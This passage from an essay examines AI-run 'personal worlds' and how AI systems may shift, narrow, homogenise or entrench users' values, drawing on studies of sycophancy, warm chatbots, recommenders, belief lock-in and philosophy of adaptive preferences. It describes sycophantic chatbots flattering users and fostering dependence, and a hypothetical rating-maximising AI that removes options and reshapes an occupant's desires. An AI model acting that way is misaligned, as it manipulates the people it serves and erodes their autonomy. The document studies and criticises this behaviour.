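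The two-week result is less certain than the immediate one. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, and this could look like the chatbot's effect because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Averaging the ratings of all undiscussed acts doesn't reveal this drift, because the rises and falls cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore also compared discussed and undiscussed acts whose ratings had started on the same side of the scale. Right after the chats, only ratings of the discussed acts had moved, so the conversations clearly had an effect. Over the next two weeks, however, high ratings of undiscussed acts fell too, which closed some of the gap.

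*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) adds evidence that directed influence can last. Participants talked with chatbots that reasoned either from duties and rules or from overall consequences. Two weeks later, the participants' moral leanings were still shifted towards their chatbot's. The shift towards duties had partly faded, but the shift towards consequences had not.

These effects may have outlasted the one that Rahman and colleagues found because they had a direction. But the studies also measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked people to judge the same acts again, so participants could draw on arguments they remembered or repeat their last answer. Rahman and colleagues asked about values in general, after a new dilemma. A conversation might change Mara's verdict on one broken promise for weeks, even if the importance she gives to honesty in general returned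 to normal within the hour.

### Taking the user's side

The people in these experiments judged strangers' problems, but an occupant would mostly talk about her own. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed what they had done. On seven-point scales, they felt about 1 point more in the right afterwards, and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends, than people whose chatbot was not sycophantic.

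The sycophantic chatbot less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or raised that person's point of view. Agreement may therefore influence users partly by leaving considerations out. Participants still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 commercial and open models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, so the sycophantic version was not unusual.

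The less agreeable chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologise, so comparing the two chatbots doesn't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from good advice. Participants also answered right after the chat, so their answers don't show whether the effect lasted. Still, the setting is similar to a personal world, and Mara might not notice that she was being flattered. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues (2026) in which users were unlikely to notice sycophancy.

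Some users ask AI systems directly for moral judgements. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For value judgements, this meant users handing moral questions over to the AI, such as whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong.

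Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of this kind. Milder cases were more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In conversations with at least moderate potential to distort value judgements, nearly all users actively sought the AI's verdict, and few pushed back.

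Sharma and colleagues detected no case in this sample where a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. But their method could only detect a case if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might not feel any. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, but different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide.

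### Weeks of conversation

Chatting with an AI for weeks can have effects that a single chat doesn't. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned participants to them. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

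At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But the warmer versions left people sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, while the warmest put some people off. After the month, the warmer versions had brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

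People who had spent the month with a warmer chatbot were also keener to seek AI companionship in future, by 6 points, and more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, by 5 points. Among people who had only a single conversation, neither effect was detectable a month later. This suggests that the effects accumulate, but the difference may also be due to how recent the chats were, since the daily users answered at the end of a month of chats and the others had gone a month without one. Kirk and colleagues also did not assign people at random to the two studies.

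Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report a related change in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After three weeks, people who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI had become less satisfied with their real social interactions and expected to work harder to be understood by those closest to them. They had also come to treat the AI as a source of advice comparable to friends and family. Their emotional well-being was no different from that of people who had used a neutral or challenging AI.

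Neither study measured general values. But if Mara starts to find other people tiring, she will spend less time with them, and she will have to learn from the AI what she used to learn when they disagreed with her.

### Do short shifts add up?

The findings of Rahman and colleagues can be read as reassuring: people's priorities shift during a conversation with an AI system, as they would with anyone, and then return to normal. On this reading, even a lifetime of such conversations would leave Mara's values much as they were.

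However, the shift faded while people worked on a new problem without AI. In a personal world, Mara might rarely go without AI long enough for that to happen. Suppose each conversation moves her personal focus by 0.4 points, and a fraction *r* of any shift remains when the next conversation begins. As the number of conversations grows, her total shift right after each one approaches 0.4/(1 − *r*).

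| Fraction remaining at the next conversation | Shift after the first conversation | Long-run shift just after a conversation | Long-run shift just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

If half of the shift remains each time, Mara never gets back to where she started. This example uses invented numbers and treats every conversation as pushing equally hard in the same direction. People may get used to the influence, as Kirk and colleagues' participants got used to a warm chatbot. The influence of characters with different outlooks could also cancel out. But three chatbots from competing companies moved people in the same direction, so characters run by a single AI might well do so too.

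Even in the table's last row, the entire shift would fade if the conversations stopped. Lasting change would need something more, such as Mara coming to see herself as ambitious. Short interventions can sometimes have lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Arieli and colleagues (2014) in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had detectable effects four weeks later.

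Even a temporary shift in values can have lasting effects, because people make decisions while it lasts. Mara might tell her friend that she can't help him move, and by the time her priorities return to normal that evening, he will have moved without her. Sharma and colleagues similarly point out that people who act on values that aren't their own may end up in circumstances that reflect those values. Constant exposure could plausibly keep Mara's values displaced permanently, but this is untested.

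An extension of Kirk and colleagues' experiment could decide between them. Researchers would randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot several times a day, once a day or once a week for several months, while a comparison group spent the same time thinking through the same dilemmas alone. Some chatbots would focus on personal considerations and others on social ones, to separate the effect of what they say from the effect of talking at all. Participants would complete Schwartz's questionnaire before and after conversations, and again one week, one month and six months after the last one. The researchers would also record real choices, such as how much time people gave to friends.

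If short-term shifts fade between conversations, scores taken before each conversation would stay level with the comparison group's, however often people talked. If frequent exposure sustains the shifts, those scores would move in the direction the chatbot leaned, move most in the people who talked most often, and return to their earlier level once the conversations stopped. If the scores were still shifted six months after that, the conversations would have changed something more lasting than people's momentary priorities.

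## Whether many tailored worlds keep people different

The case for separate worlds depends on people continuing to differ once they live apart. Mara might give up comic dramas for composing, while people in other worlds give up everything else for gardening or chess. Or every occupant, alone and content, might come to love the same dramas.

### Three measures

Suppose an observer records what share of her time each occupant gives to each pursuit, so that one person's shares add up to 1.

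To detect narrowing, the observer calculates the Shannon entropy of a person's shares:

*H* = −Σ *s* ln *s*

Here *s* is the share of her time spent on one pursuit, and the sum covers every pursuit she spends time on. Entropy is 0 if she does only one thing and ln 3, about 1.10, if she divides her time equally among three pursuits, which is the most that three pursuits allow. If *H* falls, she is concentrating her time more narrowly.

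To detect homogenization, the observer compares people in pairs. The distance between two people is half the sum of the differences between their shares, ignoring plus and minus signs:

*D* = ½ Σ |*s*(Mara) − *s*(Ben)|

The distance between Mara and Ben is the fraction of her time that Mara would have to reassign to live like Ben. It is 0 if they live alike and 1 if they have no pursuit in common. If the average distance over all pairs falls, the group has become more alike.

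The more entrenched a person is, the better her past predicts her future. The simplest prediction is that she will be the same next year as this year, and its error is the distance *D* between her shares in the two years. If that error shrinks over time, it suggests entrenchment but doesn't prove it, because someone who never encounters anything new is easy to predict even if she could still change. An observer would also have to see how she responds to something new.

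How people divide their time is more direct evidence of their preferences than of their values. But the observer could also compare answers to a values questionnaire, either from different people or from the same person at different times.

### Four occupants and three pursuits

In an invented example, Mara, Ben, Aisha and Leo divide their time among music, gardening and comic dramas. When they enter their worlds, each spends 40% of that time on a favourite and 30% on each of the other two. Mara and Leo prefer music, Ben gardening, and Aisha the dramas. The table compares their first year with three ways they might live ten years later.

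| | Average entropy | Average distance between people | Average change since entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| At entry | 1.09 | 0.08 | |
| Each gives 80% to their own favourite | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Everyone gives 80% to comic dramas | 0.64 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Nobody has changed | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0 |

If each world builds on what its occupant already likes best, each person's tastes narrow, but the group becomes more varied. Someone looking at each person separately would see the same narrowing if all four occupants drifted to comic dramas, but the differences between them would disappear. The four AIs could cause this without communicating, if each gained by teaching its own occupant to love the dramas.

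A large distance between people doesn't show that they have kept the differences they arrived with. Suppose Mara's world turns her into a gardener and Ben's turns him into a musician, while Aisha and Leo follow their favourites. Average entropy and distance are then the same as if all four had followed their favourites. Only the average change since entry is higher, at 0.45 instead of 0.40.

Entrenchment could follow in any of these cases. If the four keep the same shares for another ten years, the prediction error is zero, whether they all watch dramas or have split into musicians, gardeners and drama fans.

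### The diversity paradox

Researchers have disagreed for years about which of these patterns recommender systems produce. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar modelled how recommendations can lead each person to buy a wider range of products while concentrating overall sales on fewer of them. A recommender that learns from past sales has little data on products that few people have bought, so it tends to show people popular items that are new to them.

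Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, illustrate the pattern with four users who each consume one item: A, B, C or D. A recommender might lead all four to consume both A and B. Each user then consumes two items instead of one, but nobody consumes C or D, and all four users consume the same things. Researchers call it the diversity paradox when individuals' consumption becomes more diverse but the group's becomes less so. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) observed something similar in a field experiment, where introducing a recommender lowered aggregate diversity while individual diversity stayed the same or rose slightly.

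Holtz and colleagues found the reverse when they analysed an experiment at Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, the company showed a shelf of ten podcasts to 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For about half of them, a neural network picked the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age group, gender and country.

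Personalization raised podcast streams by 28.90%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories each person listened to was 11.51% lower with personalization, while diversity across users was 5.96% higher. Each person's listening was less varied and had less in common with other people's, as with the four occupants when each follows a favourite.

Holtz and colleagues warn that their estimate of the fall in individual entropy is not causal, because personalization also changed who streamed podcasts. It drew in people who would otherwise have played none, and they streamed only about 1.5 each. Someone who plays a single podcast often has an entropy of 0, since about two thirds of podcasts carry only one category tag. Some of the apparent narrowing may therefore come from counting more light listeners.

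The effects also faded quickly once the experiment ended. In another version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues report that after two weeks of personalized suggestions, listeners on average returned to the habits they would have had without them. A personal world may be more like X, where the accounts people had begun to follow could outlast the algorithm's influence.

Simulations can follow people for longer. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated shoppers from Amazon purchase records and again reported the paradox, in which individual diversity rises while collective diversity falls. Largely the same team reconsidered this result in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), adding listening records from the music site Last.fm and tracking how diversity changed month by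 month over two simulated years.

At each choice, a simulated user takes one of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses on her own. The recommender retrains every month on the users' choices. The researchers measured individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a user has consumed all her items equally often and approaches 1 when one of many items accounts for almost all her consumption.

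After two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly than those with lower rates. The Amazon simulation showed the same pattern, but more weakly and less consistently. At any given adoption rate, however, individual diversity fell over time on both sites and with all eight recommenders. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the increases seen in earlier comparisons were illusory.

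That claim is too strong as a statement about what the recommender caused. The reported fall occurs at every simulated adoption rate, including zero, so users who never took a recommendation narrowed too. One reason is that when users in the model choose unaided, 40% of the items they consider come from their own past favourites and another 40% from whatever is popular. Part of the fall may also come from the measure, since a short history contains few repeats and tends to look even.

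People using the Last.fm recommenders became narrower over time, but they were still more varied than in the baseline with no recommendations. Mara could likewise become narrower than she was on arrival and still be broader than she would have been in her old town.

Variety can increase even when people try little that is new. With one of the recommenders, Last.fm users spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew, and few artists gained new listeners. A similar result for Mara might mean that she divided her evenings more evenly between the same two pursuits.

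Whether the simulated users became more alike depended on the recommender and the site. Barlacchi and colleagues measured the similarity of two people by overlap, the number of items both had consumed divided by the number at least one of them had consumed. In the Amazon simulation, average overlap more than doubled with three recommenders as adoption went from zero to 100%. One of the three pushed purchases towards a few bestsellers. When its adoption rate rose from 20% to 80%, coffee sales rose 36% and sales of electrical outlets fell 86.4%. On Last.fm, overlap rose by at most about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it.

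The Amazon data contained 1,448 items for 1,021 shoppers. The Last.fm data contained 9,254 artists for 366 listeners, so the listeners had less in common to begin with. In personal worlds, the overlap between people's items could become meaningless. If an AI writes a new drama for each occupant every night, no two people watch the same one, even if all the dramas tell the same kind of story. An observer would have to compare kinds of experience instead, and decide how finely to divide them.

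### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure personalization against different alternatives. Spotify's comparison group saw lists of popular podcasts, which give similar people the same suggestions, so personalization increased the differences between users. Lee and Hosanagar compared having a recommender with having none. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, an analysis of Netflix, estimates that switching to a popularity-based recommender would reduce engagement by 12%, and switching to a simpler form of personalization would reduce it by 4%. Both changes would make viewing less diverse. These estimates come from a model, but they agree with the Spotify result that popularity lists make people's choices more alike.

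The studies also define "aggregate diversity" differently. Some pool everyone's consumption and measure how evenly it is spread over the catalogue, while others measure how much people differ from one another. When the four invented occupants each follow a favourite, the average distance between them grows sevenfold, but the entropy of their pooled time falls from 1.10 to 1.07 because two of them favour music. A researcher with only the pooled data would report a slight loss of diversity.

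Separate personal worlds would probably keep people more different from one another than one shared world in which everyone gets what is popular. The studies don't settle whether separate worlds would keep people more or less different than a town where people choose for themselves and argue with their neighbours would. The studies also measure what people consume, which may change while their values stay the same.

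### One AI for everyone, or one each

Beliefs can also converge or harden through feedback between AI systems and their users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that the two can confirm each other's beliefs until evidence no longer changes what either believes. The AI learns what people believe and repeats it to them. They treat the repetition as independent support and become more confident, and the AI then learns from their increased confidence.

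In their mathematical model, *N* agents try to estimate an unknown number, such as the number of beans in a jar. One agent is an AI and the other *N* − 1 are people. Each agent takes a new, imprecise look at the jar at every step and combines what it has seen with the beliefs of the agents it trusts. A trust matrix records how much weight each agent gives to the others. With three people, it looks like this:

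| | AI's belief | Mara's belief | Ben's belief | Aisha's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the AI gives to | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| Weight Mara gives to | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight Ben gives to | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight Aisha gives to | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 0 means ignoring the other agent, and 1 means trusting its belief as much as one's own. A weight of 0.5 means counting half the confidence the other agent claims. People talk only to the AI, so the weights between them are 0.

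Mara mistakenly treats the AI's belief as separate evidence, although it already includes her own. Suppose the AI becomes more confident by one unit. Each of the *N* − 1 people then adds λ2 units to their own confidence, and the AI adds λ1 times each of those increases to its own. One round therefore turns the original unit into (*N* − 1)λ1λ2 units. The increase shrinks with each round if this number is below 1, but grows exponentially if it is above 1. Exponential growth eventually outweighs the evidence from the jar, which accumulates only steadily, so early errors become permanent.

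Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold is

(*N* − 1)λ1λ2 = 1

Everyone's estimate converges on the true number at or below the threshold, but above it the probability of reaching that number is zero. In numerical tests, 15 runs at 0.9 approached the true number, and 15 runs at 1.1 all settled on wrong numbers.

If 100 people share one AI, *N* is 101 and lock-in requires λ1λ2 to exceed 0.01, so trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. For one person alone with an AI, *N* is 2 and λ1λ2 must exceed 1, so at least one of them must trust the other's belief more than its own.

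Qiu and colleagues claim that personalizing AI systems "merely shrinks" the echo chamber from one for everybody to one for each user, because lock-in can occur with any number of agents. Their formula supports that reason, but lock-in can be much harder to reach for a single user than for a group. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Case | λ1 | λ2 | Value of the formula | Outcome |
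|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people share one AI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | Lock-in |
| One person has her own AI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | Truth |
| 100 people share an AI that divides a total trust of 1 among them | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Truth |
| One person has an AI that gives all of that trust to her | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Truth |
| One person trusts 50 AI characters separately | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | Lock-in |

If an AI's trust in each person stays the same, moving from a shared AI to separate ones can prevent lock-in. If its total trust stays the same, the move has no effect, because each separate AI places in one person all the trust that the shared AI divided among, say, a hundred. Trust in each person probably does depend on the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to a poll of five million than to a talk with five friends. An AI that serves only Mara would have good reason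 to give her views a lot of weight.

The last row extends their theorem to a personal world. Mara's piano teacher, neighbours and friends may all be characters run by AI. If they learn her beliefs and repeat them, and she counts each as a separate witness, she is in a feedback loop with fifty branches. Even slight trust in each of them is then enough for her own opinions to come back to her as apparent common knowledge. Living alone with an AI therefore protects her less if she believes she lives among many separate people.

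A hundred people who shared an AI would all settle on the same wrong number, whereas a hundred people with their own AIs would start from different errors and could settle on a hundred different wrong numbers. Personalization would then have kept people different, but each person would still be locked in to a wrong number.

The model concerns questions with a true answer, such as the number of beans. There may be no correct answer to how much composing should matter to Mara. "Converging on a falsehood" has no clear meaning for such a value, but unearned confidence can still grow. If everyone around Mara repeats her opinion that art matters more than friendship, she may hold it more firmly without having learned anything that supports it.

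### Simulated believers and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on a question taken from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played an authority that saw the group's opinions and advised each person. On all four topics they tested, the group's opinions became less diverse and settled near one extreme. On one topic, opinions started in two balanced camps and ended at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

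The instructions may account for some of this. They described the authority to the simulated people as having expertise, required them to take a clear stance, and forbade them from answering that an issue is complex. Real people can remain undecided. The simulation also included no new evidence that could have corrected the group.

Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a dataset containing a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. From the concepts users mentioned, they selected those related to morality, politics or religion and measured how diverse these were. Over the year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

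The researchers also checked whether the trend in diversity turned downward whenever a new version of a model replaced an old one, since the new version would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, it did at all three replacements. When they followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and can't say why the drops occurred. People may bring different questions to a new model because it is better at different tasks. They can also discuss fewer moral topics with a chatbot without their values changing.

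### What pushes separate worlds together

If one company's model ran a million separate worlds, its habits would reach all the occupants. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, connect this to "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Their decisions can become correlated even if the people differ. A blind spot in the model would then produce the same mistake in every world, and nobody would be left who had done things another way.

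Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies in which generative AI improved individuals' stories and ideas but made them more like one another's. They add that alignment training may compress people's varied preferences into a smaller range of responses. Buying from competing companies might do little to keep people different, because chatbots from three of them shifted people's values in the same direction.

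They don't think homogenization is inevitable. Its strength should depend on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how varied people's questions are, and how closely people follow the advice. Greater personalization may weaken it. In a personal world, an occupant would find it hard to escape the AI's influence by ignoring its advice, because the AI's choices become her surroundings.

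Occupants could become alike even if a different model ran each world, because the models could share an objective. Suppose each AI tries to maximize its occupant's ratings over many years. If most people can learn to love comfort and easy stories, and few can learn to love counterpoint, the AIs will keep independently steering people toward comfort and easy stories. The result would depend on traits people have in common, such as how readily they form habits. An objective that gave weight to the aims each person had on entering would weaken this tendency, but it would risk entrenching those aims.

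### What pushes them apart

Private histories, by contrast, tend to make people more different. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a slight initial preference for one thing over another grows with every exposure. If Mara starts out liking music slightly more than gardening, and Ben the reverse, identical AIs with identical objectives can turn her into a musician and him into a gardener. Chance could have the same effect if a first lesson happened to go well in one world and badly in the other.

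The occupants would also lack a common culture. Today, people with different tastes still hear some of the same songs and follow some of the same news, and they adjust to one another when they talk. Mara's AI could give her music that nobody else has heard, and after twenty years Ben might not recognise it as music. Yampolskiy suggests that people visit one another's worlds, which would counter this if they still wanted to visit.

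Tailored worlds could make people more different in some ways and more alike in others. Mara could become devoted to a musical style of her own while Ben breeds roses that grow nowhere else, and both could come to care less about other people's needs. A questionnaire about their general values would show this convergence, but a comparison of their pursuits would not.

Differences produced this way may be worth less than they seem. If the worlds create people's disagreements, those disagreements are not evidence that people need separate worlds. Still, some of the differences that people now cherish also began with an accident, such as the town they were born in or the instrument an aunt owned.

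### Shielding values on purpose

People may also use AI deliberately to keep their values, or their children's, from changing.

Parents who want to raise children in a minority tradition have always had to work hard. They check books and films, find suitable lessons, and try to live near families who agree with them. Their children may miss out on the qualifications and contacts they would need to work elsewhere. Even then, the children grow up and meet other people, and the elders who made the rules eventually die.

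AI could remove each of these obstacles. It could write thousands of novels that fit a community's beliefs and are as gripping as anything published outside. It could teach calculus very well and leave evolution out of biology. It could read a teenager's messages and respond to the first sign of doubt. If AI does most of the work in the economy, a closed upbringing costs a child little income. If medicine greatly extends human life, the same elders could still be making the rules a thousand years from now. A personal world would shield its occupant most completely, because everything the occupant encounters passes through the AI.

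This forecast assumes that AI can reliably shut out the outside world, that people will want it to, and that governments will let them. The AI systems would only have to do what families and congregations ask, so the forecast doesn't depend on a rogue AI or a tyrant.

There is a serious case that shielding people inside tailored worlds would help keep them different. Large cultures tend to absorb small ones, partly because they offer more films, books and careers. AI would let a community of two hundred people have its own literature. The outside world may also become more dangerous, with media engineered to hold attention and persuasion fitted to each person's weaknesses. A community could keep these out without hiding from better ideas. Without protection, people could also accept a series of small changes that each seemed reasonable at the time, and end up with values that would have horrified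 them at the start.

Having a variety of protected communities can also make it less likely that a valuable practice disappears everywhere. Suppose that each of fifty communities has a 90% chance of losing the practice within a century, and that what happens in one has no effect on the others. The chance that all fifty lose it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, compared with 90% for a single world culture facing the same odds. This calculation fails if the fifty communities get their tutors and novels from the same model, because they might all lose the practice for the same reason.

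The opposing argument is that shields preserve only the differences that exist when they go up. Communities stay far apart, but the members of each grow more alike, and each generation becomes easier to predict from the last. New ways of living appear less often, since many arise when traditions meet or when someone leaves to start something else. Shields also preserve mistakes, because a community that believes some group is inferior might never meet anyone from it.

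Nozick's framework depends on people learning by trying different ways of life, and shields would prevent that too. A person who has never encountered another way of life can't compare it with her own. A thousand sealed communities would contain great variety, but their members wouldn't learn from it.

Many people are more attached to a belief central to their lives than to any general principle about forming beliefs. If an AI tells a congregation that its faith rests on an error, the congregation may well replace the AI with one that defends the faith. An optimist could answer that people who had thought carefully would want their beliefs to respond to reasons, so they would open the shields themselves, and an AI that followed their extrapolated volition would help them. But extrapolation doesn't easily settle this, because someone has to decide whether a believer's refusal to reconsider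 is an obstacle to her volition or part of it.

Much of the disagreement is about what the shields would keep out. If outside influence is mainly manipulation, they protect people who would otherwise succumb to it, but if it is mainly evidence, argument and friendship, they cut people off from the usual ways of correcting a mistake. Real influence is a mixture, and the AI that sorts it would work for the people who want the shield, so it could classify a neighbour's honest question as an attack.

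The case for shielding is weakest when parents choose it for a child. An adult who enters a protected world already has values to protect, but a newborn has almost none, so her world would have to follow someone else's instructions. If children were raised this way in a thousand different worlds, their values would vary widely by the distance measure, but their parents' instructions might predict each child's adult values better than anything the child had done or thought.

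## When a change of values is the occupant's own

Unlike a newborn, Mara arrived with values, and after ten years in her world they have changed. She entered as a composer. She now wants only entertainment, and she says she is content. People in the ordinary world change this much without anyone objecting, so the change alone doesn't show that something went wrong. It could have come about in at least three ways:

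- Mara drifted. Each month the AI supplied slightly more comedy because she rated it well, and one spring she noticed that she hadn't touched the piano since autumn.
- Mara gave up on something out of reach. Frustrating lessons lowered her ratings, so the AI let the good teachers move away. Unable to improve, she concluded that composing was a pompous waste of time.
- Mara decided. She finished a string quartet, felt that she had nothing more to express in music, explained this to her friends, and stopped.

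Her evenings and her ratings are now the same in all three cases. Philosophers have offered several tests that might distinguish the cases: whether her earlier self would approve of the change, whether her later self does, whether she approves on reflection, whether the process respected her reasoning, and whether she would have changed anyway.

### Asking the earlier Mara or the later one

When she entered, Mara would probably have objected to the way her values later drifted. But Forrester argues in *The Desire Machine* that nearly every change of desire looks like a mistake when people judge it by their earlier desires, because people tend to bring about what they want and stop trying once they no longer want it. To a child who longs to be an astronaut, losing that longing would be a disaster, because it would make a trip to space less likely. A rule that followed earlier desires would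 therefore forbid the ordinary changes in desire that come with growing up.

Judging a change of values by the person's later desires allows for growing up, but it also allows far too many other changes. Forrester compares acquiring a desire to go to Mars with acquiring a desire to take up woodworking. A person who acquired either desire would be glad to have it. Woodworking seems the better choice because it is easier to satisfy, but by that reasoning the best desires are those the world already satisfies. Forrester imagines a machine that uses minor brain surgery to make people want whatever actually happens. They end up content, but they lose any reason to act and become lethargic.

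He contrasts the desire machine with Nozick's experience machine, which simulates any experience a person wants. The desire machine instead changes a person's desires to fit the world. A personal world could do both, by giving Mara more comedy and making her fonder of it.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Someone whose values may change should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Take Mara's earlier ratings: 6 for a day of composing and, for a day of entertainment, 4 at entry and 9 once she has changed. If the entry self has weight *w* and the changed self has the rest, entertainment scores

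4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

This is more than 6 whenever *w* is below 0.6, so composing scores higher only if the Mara who entered counts for more than 60% of the total.

The difficulty is how to set the weights. If every day's Mara counted equally, the AI would again gain by changing her early, as it did when each day's Mara rated that day. Pettigrew can reply that the weights need not be equal, because Mara may owe something extra to the younger self who gave up holidays and sleep to learn harmony. But Mara has to set the weights at some particular time, and if she does so after she has changed, she may feel that she owes the composer nothing.

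L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises doubt about whether the earlier self can judge such a change. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Someone without children can't compare the two lives by imagining them. She could ask parents, but they have already changed, and their reports may not tell her what having a child would be like for her. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

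Mara's AI might forecast her reactions better than any parent could forecast a friend's. It could tell her on arrival that after ten years of comedy she would rate her evenings 9. Even if that forecast were perfect, she would still have to decide whether she wanted to become the person who gives that rating.

The earlier and the later Mara can also both be right. Comedy may now be better for her than the piano, which she no longer enjoys, even though she would have done better to avoid the change when she entered. In that case, an AI that had wrongly turned her into a spectator would still not be entitled to make her return to the piano.

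### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) uses the fox to explain adaptive preferences, which people form because they believe certain options are closed to them. He asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have adjusted to what people can get. The fox would say he loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, but he thinks them sour only because he expected to go without.

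Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition describes two objections Elster makes to satisfying such preferences. The first is that if people adapted to everything, anything we did would satisfy their preferences, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

Both objections apply to the Mara who gave up. She adapted to the loss of her teachers, so her contentment is not evidence that the AI was right to let them go. Her position is also worse than the fox's in one respect, because the AI controls what she can reach and then treats her lack of interest in something as a reason not to offer it. Nobody hung the grapes high to change the fox's mind. The Mara who drifted fits the fable less well, because her piano was in the room the whole time.

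In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum gives cases with much more at stake. Vasanti, an Indian woman, stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought of abuse as part of a woman's lot. Jayamma accepted lower pay than men for heavier work at a brick kiln. Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for political principles, because habit, fear and low expectations have deformed them.

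Critics of this kind of argument ask what right feminists have to tell women what to want. Nussbaum answers, in part, that governments should ensure that people can live in certain ways but leave them free not to. By that standard, Mara could watch comedy every night, as long as she could still take up composing if she chose. A world without good teachers would fail that requirement. Nussbaum was writing about constitutional guarantees, though, and few people would consider piano lessons as essential as clean water. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, also complains that Nussbaum never clearly explains what makes a preference adaptive.

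Like the women in Andhra Pradesh, Mara doesn't want to return to her old life. But the programme made the women more discontented. They began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor, so their new preferences can't have been a way of accepting what they had. Mara's change made her easier to please with things the AI could readily supply. This is a reason for suspicion, though it isn't proof, since good friends can make a person more contented and a demagogue can make her less so.

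Adaptive preferences also have defenders. Nearly everyone adjusts to what is possible, and much of this adjustment is sensible. A man who will never play professional football and comes to prefer coaching children hasn't deceived himself. If he looks back on how he came to coaching and still approves, it seems presumptuous to call his preference defective. A critic may answer that someone who lowers her ambitions to avoid frustration wastes her talents, however pleased she is with the result. The defender can reply that no one is obliged to use their talents. On this view, the person's own appraisal separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones, so that appraisal needs to be reliable.

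### Approval on reflection

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. A reluctant smoker, for example, wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. Gerald Dworkin used this distinction in his account of autonomy, in which autonomous people can reflect on their immediate preferences and accept or change them according to what they want to want.

Mara fails this test if she binges on dramas and despises herself for it. She passes if she is glad, on a rested Sunday morning, that comedy is all she wants. Passing her seems right if she stopped composing after finishing her quartet and thinking it over, but the other two Maras could be equally glad and would then pass too.

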